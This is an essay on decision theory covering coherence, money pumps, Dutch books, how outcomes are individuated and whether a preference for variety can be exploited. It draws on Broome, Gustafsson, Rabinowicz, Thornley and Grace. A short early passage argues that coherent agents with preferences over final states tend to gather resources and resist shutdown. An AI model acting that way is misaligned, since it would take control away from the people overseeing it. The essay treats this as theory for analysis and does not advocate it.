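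Shah has agreed that coherence is more informative once we know what an agent would do in situations it never meets. Suppose we know that an agent would choose ABA over AAA, AAA over BBB, and BBB over ABA. No utility function over the eight three-day histories fits these choices, because u(ABA) would have to be greater than itself. The agent is therefore incoherent if an outcome covers only the three days. If an outcome also includes what the agent turned down, "ABA instead of AAA" and "ABA instead of BBB" are different outcomes. We can then assign a utility of 1 to each of the three outcomes the agent would choose and 0 to each of the three it would refuse, which removes the conflict. Knowing an agent's hypothetical choices therefore makes coherence more informative only if we limit what counts as part of an outcome.

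### What coherence makes likely

Coherence might be evidence about an agent's behaviour even if it rules out no behaviour. Whether it is evidence depends on the kind of outcome the agent cares about.

Suppose an agent cares only about which final state it reaches. A left door leads to one final state, and a right door lets it choose among three others. If we assign four different utilities to the four states in every possible way, the best state is behind the right door in three quarters of the cases. Most coherent preferences of this kind therefore favour the door that keeps more options open. Similar reasoning suggests that many agents with preferences about final states would gather resources and resist shutdown, since both leave them more states to choose from.

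This tendency disappears when outcomes are complete records of what the agent does and observes. In the A/B example, four of the eight three-day histories begin with A and four begin with B. The best history therefore begins with A in exactly half of the possible ways to assign eight different utilities to them, so coherence alone gives us no reason to expect one first step over the other. The same holds for longer records as long as every action leaves equally many of them open, so coherent preferences over such records have no general tendency to favour seeking power.

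Both calculations treat every assignment of utilities as equally likely, but agents that come from a particular design or history may have some preferences much more often than others.

### Whether anyone could observe incoherence

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, doubted that we can tell from an agent's real behaviour whether it is coherent. The vNM axioms apply to preferences at a single moment between lotteries, most of which the agent never faces. Real behaviour is a series of choices over time, and only one whole history happens.

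In one of Ngo's examples, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at an instant, the agent seems to have paid $150 to end up where it started, but if outcomes are whole histories, it may just like travelling in a circle.

Ngo argued that using such states as outcomes would exclude some reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world may not show at any single moment whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be false. Shah suggested to Ngo a similar case, in which a musician wants to play a great song from beginning to end. The musician would not be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

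We could add a record of the past to the state, as we did with yesterday's letter in the A/B example. In the author's case, the record only has to show whether any year so far has passed without a reader. But the state then includes part of the history, so we still have to ask how much of the history an outcome may include.

States without such a record raise the opposite problem, because an agent never returns to exactly the same one. The traveller arrives back in San Francisco slightly older and with new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, but the second outcome also includes her memory of refusing. People usually ignore such differences, though no axiom tells them to. Ngo concluded that we can find incoherence in behaviour only if we first group outcomes by the features that humans consider important. He recommended giving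 up formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour. He had compared two definitions of coherent behaviour, one for states and one for histories. He later lost confidence in both but stood by the general argument.

### Pressure towards coherence

Ronny Fernandez's essay *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important link between coherence and goals. Grace proposed one such link. She argued that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and that inventing a utility function to fit its behaviour does not show that it is coherent.

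In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

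Grace compared this with two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still for now, but we expect the second couple to settle their disagreement and drive off.

An incoherent agent might correct itself, be corrected by its designers, or lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace expects such corrections to be small. An agent whose valuation of a red ball varies between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It would then waste less and pursue its existing aims more effectively. She therefore guesses that pressure towards coherence usually makes agents more goal-directed and rarely produces anything like the twitching creature. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, as she acknowledges, and it hasn't stopped humans from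 making the Allais choices.

None of this favours uniform outcomes. Grace notes that an agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days is under no internal pressure to change, because its preferences don't conflict. The same is true of the A/B agent. Her reasoning suggests that if its bonus for each change wavered between 3 and 7, the bonus would settle somewhere in that range. Any bonus in that range still makes ABA the agent's best three-day history.

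Some of Shah's critics appeal to how developers train AI systems. Training often rewards the results a system achieves, so a system that travelled in circles would get low scores, and further training would remove both the habit and any wish to travel in circles for its own sake. Shah agrees that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but this argument relies on a fact about training that doesn't follow from the vNM theorem.

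One of Shah's defenders illustrated the gap with a classroom stock market. The pupils don't care about making pretend money and only want to push the prices to numbers they find funny. They leave many easy profits for others to take, yet they get what they want. A critic replied that the pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to traders who behave coherently. Whether that would happen depends on the rules of the market.

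Training that rewards results doesn't have to favor uniform results either. Someone who scores a week's menus as a whole can give the highest score to a week of seven different dinners. A system trained on those scores could put great weight on results and still prefer variety.

### Which differences count

If some facts should be left out of outcomes, we need a rule for deciding which. Broome discussed the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he would go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

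Maurice's preferences form a cycle if there are only three outcomes. With four, they don't:

| Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Home, without being a coward |
| 2 | Rome |
| 3 | Mountaineering |
| 4 | Home, as a coward |

This description seems to capture what Maurice cares about, but we can remove any cycle in the same way. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can redescribe the first A as "A when the alternative is B" and the last as "A when the alternative is C". Unless we limit such descriptions, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

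*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) gives a less sympathetic example. Herb wants only a high return on his investment. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares and Renault shares to Volkswagen shares, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, so he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. He too can avoid the cycle by treating Fiat as two different outcomes, depending on whether Volkswagen is on offer.

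Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also stated this as a rational requirement of indifference, which says that an agent must not prefer one outcome to another if they differ only in ways that cannot justify a preference. Maurice may distinguish his two ways of staying at home, because being a coward can make staying there worse. But Volkswagen's presence on a list doesn't change what Herb earns from Fiat, so Herb may not treat Fiat as a different outcome when Volkswagen is listed.

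This solution conflicts with the view, which many decision theorists inherit from David Hume, that preferences can be irrational only in combination. A requirement of indifference makes some preferences irrational on their own. Broome therefore argued that followers of Hume must either give up their view or accept that rationality allows any pattern of actual choices.

In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) tries to save the Humean view by arguing that decision theory already assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and that judging the description belongs to a separate theory. He uses Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who would choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But if the two apples are the only choices, the guest politely takes the small one and leaves the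 big one for the host. A description without politeness leaves out something the guest cares about. Filipović replies that Herb cares which other shares are on offer, so a rule that includes everything relevant to the agent would permit his preferences too.

The philosopher James Dreier proposes testing such descriptions by asking about choices that could never arise. We could ask Maurice whether he would prefer mountaineering to staying at home if staying at home weren't cowardly. If he would, he still has a cycle, because he also prefers a day at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. The test can therefore find inconsistencies that the longer description would hide. But Filipović points out that Herb can pass it by preferring "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, which doesn't seem to make his preferences any more reasonable.

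Broome's rule is stricter but sometimes hard to apply. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly having just refused to climb one. To decide whether this feeling justifies a distinction, we have to know whether it makes the day worse, and that seems to depend on whether Maurice is right to care about it. Filipović concludes that limits based on the agent's own interests permit too much, while any other limits need a theory of good reasons that goes beyond consistency. He suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required only in some areas of life.

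Another option, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to choose the description that best balances simplicity against fit with the agent's preferences as a whole. This doesn't require judging the agent's reasons. A separate entry for every pair of alternatives would fit Herb's preferences perfectly, but it would be nearly as long as a list of his choices. Other philosophers and economists accept that some utility function always fits. They use expected utility theory to organize what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires, not as a standard the agent could fail to meet.

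### What the agent could have kept

The same question affects money pumps. Gustafsson's job candidate pays the dean $20 to keep a full professorship because she foresees that refusing would leave her with an associate post. A defender of her preferences might say that she dislikes one version of the professorship, "the full professorship less $20 when I could have kept it for free". If she likes this less than the associate post, she will refuse to pay, and the dean's plan fails.

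Gustafsson answers that without limits on such descriptions, any series of choices would be compatible with rationality. His own principle, which is close to Broome's, is that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. He then argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one could have kept something for free. The candidate has the same job and money whether or not the payment was avoidable, so the two descriptions refer to a single outcome.

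This principle allows some distinctions that involve an alternative. Gustafsson thinks Maurice may care about being a coward, but not about what the alternative to staying at home is. The outcome at the top of Maurice's ranking is then "home, without being a coward", and he could choose between this and mountaineering if, for example, he had just climbed a harder mountain and nobody could accuse him of cowardice. If he still preferred mountaineering, he would have a real cycle, and a money pump could exploit it.

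The principle depends on a judgment about which preferences are rational, and people can disagree about it. Anyone who agrees with Diamond that a coin toss can be fairer than a direct choice also cares about what might have happened. To apply the principle to them, we would first have to decide whether fairness is a good enough reason for their preference.

### Testing the bonus for change

AB and AA differ in what happens on the second day, so the A/B agent doesn't need to distinguish between outcomes by what it turned down. The bonus does require distinguishing ABA from AAB, which contain the same days in a different order. Under Gustafsson's principle, these would be the same outcome only if it were irrational to care about order. But someone can prefer alternating days of work and rest to having all the work first without making a mistake in reasoning. Liking change is an intelligible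 reason for the preference, and it applies in the same way to every day. Those who defend separability between lives object instead that variety among lives has no moral value of its own.

The utility function is also short, since three numbers (10, 9 and 5) determine the utility of every history of any length. An arbitrary policy for ten days could require a table with 1,023 entries, one for each situation in which the agent might have to choose between A and B, and Shah's U would have to depend on every entry.

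A short utility function isn't necessarily the right one, because some policies are simple too. Suppose an agent alternates between A and B. Its utility might be the A/B utility, or it might be 1 for perfect alternation and 0 for everything else. We could test this by forcing the agent to have A on the first two days and letting it choose on the third. With the A/B utility it would choose B for the sake of the change, while with the other it would be indifferent, because it could no longer get the 1.

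The A/B utility also predicts prices. Suppose each dollar the agent spends lowers its utility by 1, and only the last day is still undecided:

| Yesterday | What it will get if it doesn't pay | What it can buy | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, adding 10 | B, adding 14 | $4 |
| B | B, adding 9 | A, adding 15 | $6 |

After a day of A, with two days left, the agent would pay up to $5 to switch to B immediately, because the best history it can reach by switching is ABA, worth 39, and the best it can reach otherwise is AAB, worth 34. It should also be indifferent between ABB for certain and a coin toss between ABA and BBB.

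Any of these predictions could turn out false. If the agent refused to pay $3 for B on the last day after a day of A, or paid $7 for A after a day of B, it would not have the A/B utility. We can't make such predictions about a fourth company from Herb's list of dislikes, because we would have to ask him how he felt about its shares next to each of the others. We could treat the A/B agent the same way and add an exception whenever a prediction failed, say for changes that fall on a Wednesday. Each exception would make the utility function longer, and our only reason for adding it would be that the agent had done something we didn't expect.

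## Whether a preference for variety can be exploited by a money pump

An agent that likes change will sometimes pay to swap A for B and then pay again to swap B for A. Someone who saw only the swaps might think a money pump was exploiting the agent, since it paid twice and ended up with what it had at the start. Whether the agent is worse off depends on how much it values having A, then B, then A again, compared with keeping A throughout.

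### Paying to switch and to switch back

Suppose the A/B agent is due to have A on all three days, and each dollar it spends lowers its utility by 1. On the second and third mornings, a dealer offers to switch it to the other letter, for $3 each time. If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with A again and is $6 poorer. The table compares its four possible responses with those of an agent that gets no bonus for change.

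| Response | History | Fees | Utility for the A/B agent | Utility without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | AAA | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Switch on the third day only | AAB | 3 | 31 | 26 |
| Switch on the second day only | ABB | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Switch on both days | ABA | 6 | 33 | 23 |

The A/B agent does best by switching twice. It pays 6 for a history worth 9 more to it than AAA, so it comes out 3 ahead. An agent that adds up the values of its days would lose 7 by making the same trades, 6 in fees and 1 for having a day of B. If it made them, the dealer would have exploited it. The trades are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the trades alone whether the agent has lost.

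The dealer can't charge the A/B agent more than the changes are worth to it. At $5 a switch, its four results would be 30, 29, 28 and 29, so it would keep A. Over a long future, alternating gives it an average of 14.5 a day and repeating A gives it 10, so it would pay up to $4.50 a day to alternate. These payments would eventually add up to a lot of money, as people's spending on meals does over a lifetime.

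If the A/B agent knows a finite series of offers in advance, the offers can't leave it worse off than refusing them all, because it chooses the best history it can still reach after fees, and refusing everything is always an option. Endless series are harder to handle. Gustafsson considers a dealer who pays more and more for each further trade but takes everything back, with an extra charge, from anyone who never stops. Each offer looks attractive, even to an agent that only wants more money. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require an agent with foresight to accept every offer. If the agent expected to accept all the later offers, it should refuse the first, because accepting it would lead to a loss.

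Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a more familiar example. A traveller pays an airline to take her to Paris and then pays it to bring her home. She ends up where she started with less money, like the victim of a money pump, but she may have wanted to spend some time in Paris and come back. Grace concludes that rationality doesn't determine which units people should care about, so they needn't value each small part of a situation separately.

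This traveller differs from one who wastes her money. Suppose someone always finds the other city more attractive than the one she is in, but would rather stay at home than pay for the round trip. If she buys both tickets, she has wasted both fares. The money is not wasted if she prefers the whole trip, at its full price, to staying where she was. The A/B agent does not waste its money, because it prefers ABA less $6 to AAA.

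### Pumps that work against foresight

The job candidate fails the test, because she prefers her original contract to the same contract less the fees. Foresight saved her from the dean's simplest scheme, in which the trading ended as soon as she refused an offer. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes a more persistent trader. Suppose the dean visits three times and offers the next contract for $20 each time, repeating any offer that the candidate refused. Her result depends only on how many exchanges she makes:

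| Exchanges | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full professorship |
| 1 | Assistant professorship, less $20 |
| 2 | Associate professorship, less $40 |
| 3 | Full professorship, less $60 |

She prefers each result to the one above it, so on the last visit she will make an exchange, whatever she holds. On the second visit she knows this, so she is choosing between ending with one more exchange and ending with one fewer, and she prefers one more. The same reasoning applies to the first visit. She therefore makes all three exchanges and pays $60 to end up with the contract she began with, even though she foresaw this outcome.

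Gustafsson objects that this argument requires the candidate to predict that she would choose rationally even after refusing an offer she ought to have accepted. Someone who has just made an irrational choice has less reason to trust her later ones. Gustafsson's own version therefore puts the payment first, so that paying $20 ends the trading.

Gustafsson's proof uses only choices that she can reach without making a mistake. If she could reach the third offer that way, she would take the assistant post there, so refusing the associate post at the second offer would have been a mistake. This means she can't reach the third offer without making a mistake. The same reasoning shows that she can't reach the second offer without one either, so she must pay at the start. If small, equal additions of money don't change her preferences, he can extend the series until she pays more than $1,000,000.

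### Pumps against violating independence

Gustafsson's other money pumps don't require cyclic preferences. One exploits agents that violate independence, and we can try it on Alice and Bob, the couple in Scott Garrabrant's example. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but if they have an 80% chance of moving to California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback.

Suppose they have planned on Atlanta. A dealer offers to make this plan final for a fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.1 whatever happens. If they decline and the California job falls through, he will let them switch to Boston for free. They know they would accept, because without the job they prefer Boston. Declining the first offer therefore amounts to planning on Boston, which has a geometric average of 4.20. Paying gives them √(2.3 × 8.1) ≈ 4.32, so they pay. They could have kept the same plan for free by refusing both offers.

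The dealer cannot exploit the A/B agent. The agent prefers ABA to AAA, and it still prefers ABA if there is an 80% chance of getting BBB either way. It therefore has no reason to pay to stop itself from making a later choice it already agrees with.

A related pump targets the choices in the Allais paradox. Suppose someone makes the usual choices, preferring the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. A coin toss decides what she holds. On heads, she gets the safer option from the second pair, and on tails, the riskier option from the first. After the toss, a dealer will offer to exchange her option for the other one in its pair for €2. She would accept in either case. Before the toss, her chances are as follows:

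| | Chance of €5 million | Chance of €1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she will keep what she gets | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| If she will make the exchange | 5% | 50% | 45%, and €2 poorer in every case |

Her plan to exchange therefore leaves every chance the same and costs her €2. If the dealer offers to call off the exchange in advance for €1, she will pay. This argument assumes only that, given the same chances, she prefers to have more money. Gustafsson notes that it doesn't assume she should be neutral about risk.

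### Choice points and parts of a world

Alice and Bob could avoid paying if they moved to Atlanta when the job fell through. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach in the decision tree, a diagram of the choices and chance events the agent may face. Once the job has fallen through, the couple can't reach California, so their earlier chance of going there shouldn't affect their choice.

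People who reject the principle say that a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson considers several ways this might work. Making the plan might change the couple's preferences, so that they no longer want Boston. But then they would have escaped by giving up the preferences the argument targets. The plan might instead make it impossible for them to choose Boston. In that case binding themselves is an additional option, and the dealer can make it expensive enough that they won't take it. Or they might care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because merely having adopted a plan gives them no reason to follow it. He doesn't extend this criticism to Machina's mother, because she cares about fairness.

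The A/B agent satisfies Decision-Tree Separability but violates separability between days, which is a different condition despite the similar name. After AB, the only histories it can still reach are ABA and ABB. It prefers ABA whether it bought the second day's B, got it for free or had no choice, and whatever it turned down earlier. But the B itself does affect its preference, because it is part of both histories the agent is comparing.

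The A/B agent doesn't commit the sunk cost fallacy either. If it paid $3 yesterday, both histories are worth 3 less, so the payment doesn't affect which is better. Having B yesterday does, because it adds 5 to the value of having A today and nothing to the value of having B again. The same is true of someone who had soup yesterday and wants something else today.

### Arguments and theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another available plan. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorems exist. The vNM theorem shows that preferences satisfying its axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't show that an agent who violates them can be exploited. Money-pump arguments try to show this, but they rest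 on substantial assumptions that might be false.

Besides Decision-Tree Separability and backward reasoning, Gustafsson explicitly assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay an exploiter for what one could have kept for free, and that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. He also assumes that the series of trades is possible, and that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, even one that never arises. For the continuity axiom, he finds only an argument that comes close to being a money pump.

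Thornley concentrated on completeness. Suppose an agent can't compare a world rich in music with a world rich in science. It prefers neither, and it still doesn't prefer the scientific world when the musical one is made slightly worse. It might trade the musical world for the scientific one, and then trade that for the slightly worse musical world. Thornley proposed that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. He showed that an agent with transitive preferences and foresight can always follow this rule without choosing against its preferences.

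Gustafsson's full case for the other axioms also relies on completeness. An agent that values variety but can't say how much welfare variety is worth may therefore have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. The A/B agent doesn't need this defence, since it can compare any two histories.

### Packages and their parts

Arguments about exploitation can also depend on an unstated assumption of additivity. In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick raised this objection to both money pumps and Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone will pay $0.20 for a bet that returns $1 if a die lands on 5, and the same for a bet on 6. She will also sell a bet on "5 or 6" for $0.30. A bookmaker sells her the two separate bets for a total of $0.40 and buys the combined bet for $0.30. If the die lands on 5 or 6, she collects $1 and pays out $1, and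 otherwise no bet pays out, so she loses $0.10 in every case.

Schick replies that the bettor might value each of the separate bets at $0.20 but both together at only $0.30. She would then refuse to buy the second after buying the first, and the bookmaker would get nothing. To show that she must lose, we have to assume that the value of one bet doesn't depend on whether she holds the other.

Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) gives an example of how this assumption can fail. A man with $2 can take a bus for $1 but would rather take a cab, which costs $6. He will risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on 6, and he would accept the same bet on 5. But he won't accept both bets, because if he lost both, he would have to walk.

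Armendt answers that the dollar amounts leave out the cab ride and the walk, which are also part of what the man stands to win or lose, and that the payoffs should be measured by their full value. If the man still thought the two bets were worth less together than separately, the likely reason would be a special dislike of losing both at once. But doubling the stake on a single bet also increases the possible loss, so someone with this reason should already doubt that his betting odds stay the same as the stakes change. The argument has to assume that they do in order to treat odds as a measure of belief, so he is rejecting the whole approach rather than finding a gap in one step.

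Armendt admits that the reply is incomplete. It explains away cases in which a package is worth less than its parts, but not cases in which it is worth more. Utility theory makes expected utilities additive, but a persistent critic can object that its founders chose some of the axioms to get that result. Armendt therefore treats the Dutch book as an illustration of a deeper fault he calls "divided-mind inconsistency", in which the bettor gives two different values to the same thing at the same time.

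His defence of additivity concerns different outcomes of a chance event, so it doesn't imply that the value of one day in a history is independent of the other days. The A/B agent values ABA at 39 whether someone describes it as a history or lists the days one by one. It would have a divided mind if it valued ABA at 29 under the second description.

Rabinowicz also denies that non-additive values have to involve a logical mistake. In his example, someone who can have only one piece of cutlery does better with a knife than with a fork, but someone who already has a knife gains more from adding a fork than from adding a second knife.

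### Deciding one thing at a time

Rabinowicz thinks that money pumps and Dutch books work only on agents that decide about each offer separately. If the job candidate could decide on all three of the dean's offers at once, she would see that refusing them all gives her the same contract for $60 less. The arguments therefore support avoiding cyclic preferences only for agents who will decide on offers one at a time.

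The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to applying this reasoning to decisions spread over time. On the dean's first visit, the candidate can only predict what she will do on later visits. She cannot choose at that point to refuse all three offers, so she never passes up a better option. In his view, her fees are more like a tax on having certain preferences, and changing her preferences because of the tax would be sour grapes.

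Rabinowicz replied that the agent might be able to decide everything at the start but not do so. Levi then argued that ignoring available options is itself irrational, so the fault lies in how she deliberates and not in her preferences. Rabinowicz thinks this is too demanding, because nobody considers every available option. He agrees that avoiding the tax doesn't justify every sacrifice. But planning every future choice in advance is hard, and people may lack the self-control to carry out such a plan, so most of us have a practical reason to want preferences that can't be exploited even when we don't plan ahead.

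The A/B agent already has such preferences. Each morning it foresees its later choices, so deciding one day at a time leads it to the same history it would have chosen at the start.

The agent can decide one day at a time without loss because it compares whole histories each time. If it instead judged each day by itself, valuing A at 10 and B at 9, it would choose A every time and get a history worth 30 when it could have had one worth 39.

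Rabinowicz mentions Tom Dougherty's pump, which requires no backward reasoning. It works on agents with cyclic preferences over packages of several things, but only if their preferences over the contents are separable in a weak sense. Even this pump can't be used to argue for separability, because the argument would be circular.

### An experiment on separate judgments

Economists call the habit of judging decisions separately *narrow bracketing*. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, measured how much people lose by it. They gave participants in a London laboratory two choices, based on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, on the same sheet. The first was between a certain gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10. The second was between a certain loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Participants knew that both results would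 count towards their payment.

Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose, so they take the certain gain and the risky loss. Adding the two results shows why this is a mistake:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain and risky loss | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| Risky gain and certain loss | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

The second combination is the first plus 10p, yet 28% of the 53 participants who played for real money chose the first. Another 45 people saw the four possible combinations with the sums worked out, and none chose it. In a survey of the American public with imaginary stakes of hundreds of dollars, the share choosing the inferior combination fell from 66% to 6% when people saw the combined results. The effect was weaker in another of the survey's examples, where 29% still chose the inferior combination after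 seeing the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain why. They estimated from the whole survey that about 89% of people judged the choices separately.

They also proved that the problem doesn't depend on a taste for risky losses. Suppose someone values a coin toss between nothing and $100 at $40, and a toss between $1,000 and $1,100 at $1,046. She dislikes both risks, but minds the second less because she is sure of getting at least $1,000. She is then offered a certain $41 in place of the first toss and a certain $1,045 in place of the second. If she judges the offers separately, she takes the $41 and keeps the second toss, for a total of $1,041 or $1,141. The opposite choices would have given her $1,045 or $1,145, with the same even odds.

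A dealer can construct such a pair whenever adding the same sum to every prize changes how much a person would give up to avoid the risk. Only people with constant absolute risk aversion, for whom the added sum never changes that amount, are safe. Anyone else who judges decisions separately will choose an inferior combination in some pair of simple, unrelated decisions. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that this also holds for expected-utility maximizers who mostly consider the total but give a little weight to separate judgments.

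The requirement is stricter if the results of different gambles can be correlated. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that someone who judges such gambles separately is safe only if they are risk-neutral, meaning they value each gamble at its average payoff and add up the averages.

The same is true of days. An agent that looked at each day separately would see no difference between a coin toss between AA and BB and one between AB and BA, so it would accept 10 cents to take the first instead of the second. If it valued change as the A/B agent does, it would lose 5 in expected utility. It would be safe from such losses only if its preferences met Fishburn's condition for utility to be a sum over days.

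The agent could therefore protect itself either by judging whole histories or by no longer caring about change. The second would prevent the loss only because the agent would no longer want what it had been losing, which is Levi's complaint about sour grapes. The laboratory participants avoided the mistake when they saw the totals, without having to change their attitude to risk.

### What the agent has to remember

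To judge whole histories, the A/B agent has to remember yesterday's letter or follow a calendar that assigns A to odd days and B to even ones. Thornley's rule requires more, because the agent must remember which options it has turned down. To keep to their plan, Alice and Bob must remember that they once had a good chance of moving to California.

An agent with a poor memory can lose money to a dealer with a better one. Suppose the A/B agent can't recall whether it had A or B yesterday. The dealer knows it had A and sells the agent another day of A, presenting it as a change. This isn't a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, because the dealer knows something the agent doesn't, and even a fully rational agent can lose to someone better informed.

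Forgetting also has a price when there is no dealer. Suppose the agent has a long future but no record of yesterday and no calendar, so it has to use the same rule every morning. If the rule is to choose A with probability p, independently each day, it changes letters with probability 2p(1 − p), and its average utility per day is

9 + p + 5 · 2p(1 − p).

This is highest when p = 0.55, at about 12.03. Always choosing A gives 10, and alternating gives 14.5. The agent would therefore pay up to about $2.47 a day for a reliable note of yesterday's letter. Without the note, it does best to choose at random. This doesn't conflict with the independence axiom, because the random sequence is still worse than perfect alternation, which the agent can't choose without the note.

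Even a forgetful agent therefore has a varied future, as long as it takes its other days into account when it chooses its rule. With a bonus of 0.5 or less, the best rule would be to have A every day. With the bonus of 5, the agent ends up with A every day only if it has to score each day separately. This could happen if it leaves each day to a different assistant who works from a fixed list of values and can't toss a coin or find out what the others are doing. If the agent can't give its assistants better instructions, it will keep losing the bonus, and this is the only case in which valuing its days additively would spare it a loss by its own standards.

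## Whether variety survives in a very large universe

The A/B agent has only two kinds of day to choose from, so any history of more than two days must repeat one of them. Any agent with more locations to fill than kinds of thing to put in them must also make copies, however much it values variety. With N locations and K distinguishable kinds, some kind must appear at least N/K times, because otherwise all the kinds together would fill fewer than N locations.

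### Copies in a varied world

A world full of copies can still be varied. With ten kinds and a million locations, a uniform world has a million copies of one kind, while an even split has 100,000 copies of each. How close an agent stays to the even split depends on how it values variety. An agent that gets a large bonus the first time it tries each of ten things will try them all, but it will spend 999,991 of a million days on its favourite. By contrast, the A/B agent keeps alternating however long it lives.

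Variety also survives if copies lose value as they accumulate, as on the Saturation View. Suppose the civilization that gets 5 units of welfare per unit of resources from contented lives and 4 from adventurous ones has 6,000 units of resources, and each kind of life is worth x/(x + 1), where x is the total welfare of that kind. The best plan puts about 2,833 units into contented lives and 3,167 into adventurous ones, which makes roughly 1,417 copies of one life and 1,056 of the other. With a larger budget, the shares of resources stay close to 47% and 53%. A civilization that simply added up welfare would make only contented lives, 3,000 of them.

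K determines how soon copying becomes unavoidable. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilization spread across the stars could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred subjective years each. MacAskill thinks a nearly ideal world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If there are 10²⁴ kinds of life, some kind must appear at least 10²⁸ times among the 10⁵² lives.

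Physics allows much finer distinctions. In *Many worlds in one*, Garriga and Vilenkin estimated how many histories are possible in a region the size of the observable universe. They divide space and time into cells and the values of each physical quantity into bins, so a history is a choice of bin for each quantity in each cell. In quantum mechanics, histories that differ too finely interfere and no longer count as separate possibilities, which keeps the number of histories finite. The natural logarithm of that number is at most about 10²⁴⁴, or less than 10¹⁵⁰ if the cells are the size of atoms. If we told lives apart that finely, 10⁵² lives could easily all be different.

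### Copies of a varied unit

The A/B agent compares each day only with the days next to it, so it doesn't mind that the same two-day stretch has happened many times before. An agent that wanted variety within each community, but never compared distant communities, would similarly find the best community and copy it. A reader of MacAskill's replies described this future as copies of an upgraded Earth and did not find it obviously worse than a more varied one.

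If variety matters because people benefit from having different neighbours, the copies lose nothing, since each Earth has as good a mix of people as a unique one would. If the variety of the whole universe matters, the copies still leave out some of the possible value. MacAskill argues in his replies to comments on the draft that a future of diverse and utterly joyful lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them were human-inspired and none were alien or artificial. If the experiences on the upgraded Earth could realize only a thousandth of the value available across all types of experience, any number of copies would be worth at most a thousandth of the maximum.

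A large civilization could also become uniform even though everyone in it values variety. MacAskill suggests that variety may be a moral public good, something that everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. Suppose ten people can each choose the best life, worth 10 to them, or one of nine other lives, worth 9. Each kind of life beyond the first adds 0.5 for everyone. If all ten choose the best life, anyone who switches loses 1 and gains only 0.5, so nobody switches. If they agreed to live ten different lives, the nine additional kinds would add 4.5 for each person, giving one person 14.5 and the others 13.5.

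### When most of the world is beyond our control

In a very large universe, most lives are unaffected by anything one agent does. Tarsney and Thomas call these lives the background population. They proved that many non-additive views come to agree with additive ones as the background grows. For any two groups we might add to the world, if the additive view prefers one of them, the non-additive view prefers the same one once the background is large enough, though how large it must be depends on the groups.

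One view ranks worlds by average welfare. Suppose the background population has an average of 5, and we can add either one person at 9 or a hundred people at 6.

| Background population | Average with one person at 9 | Average with a hundred people at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.97 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.96 |
| 1,000 | 5.004 | 5.091 |

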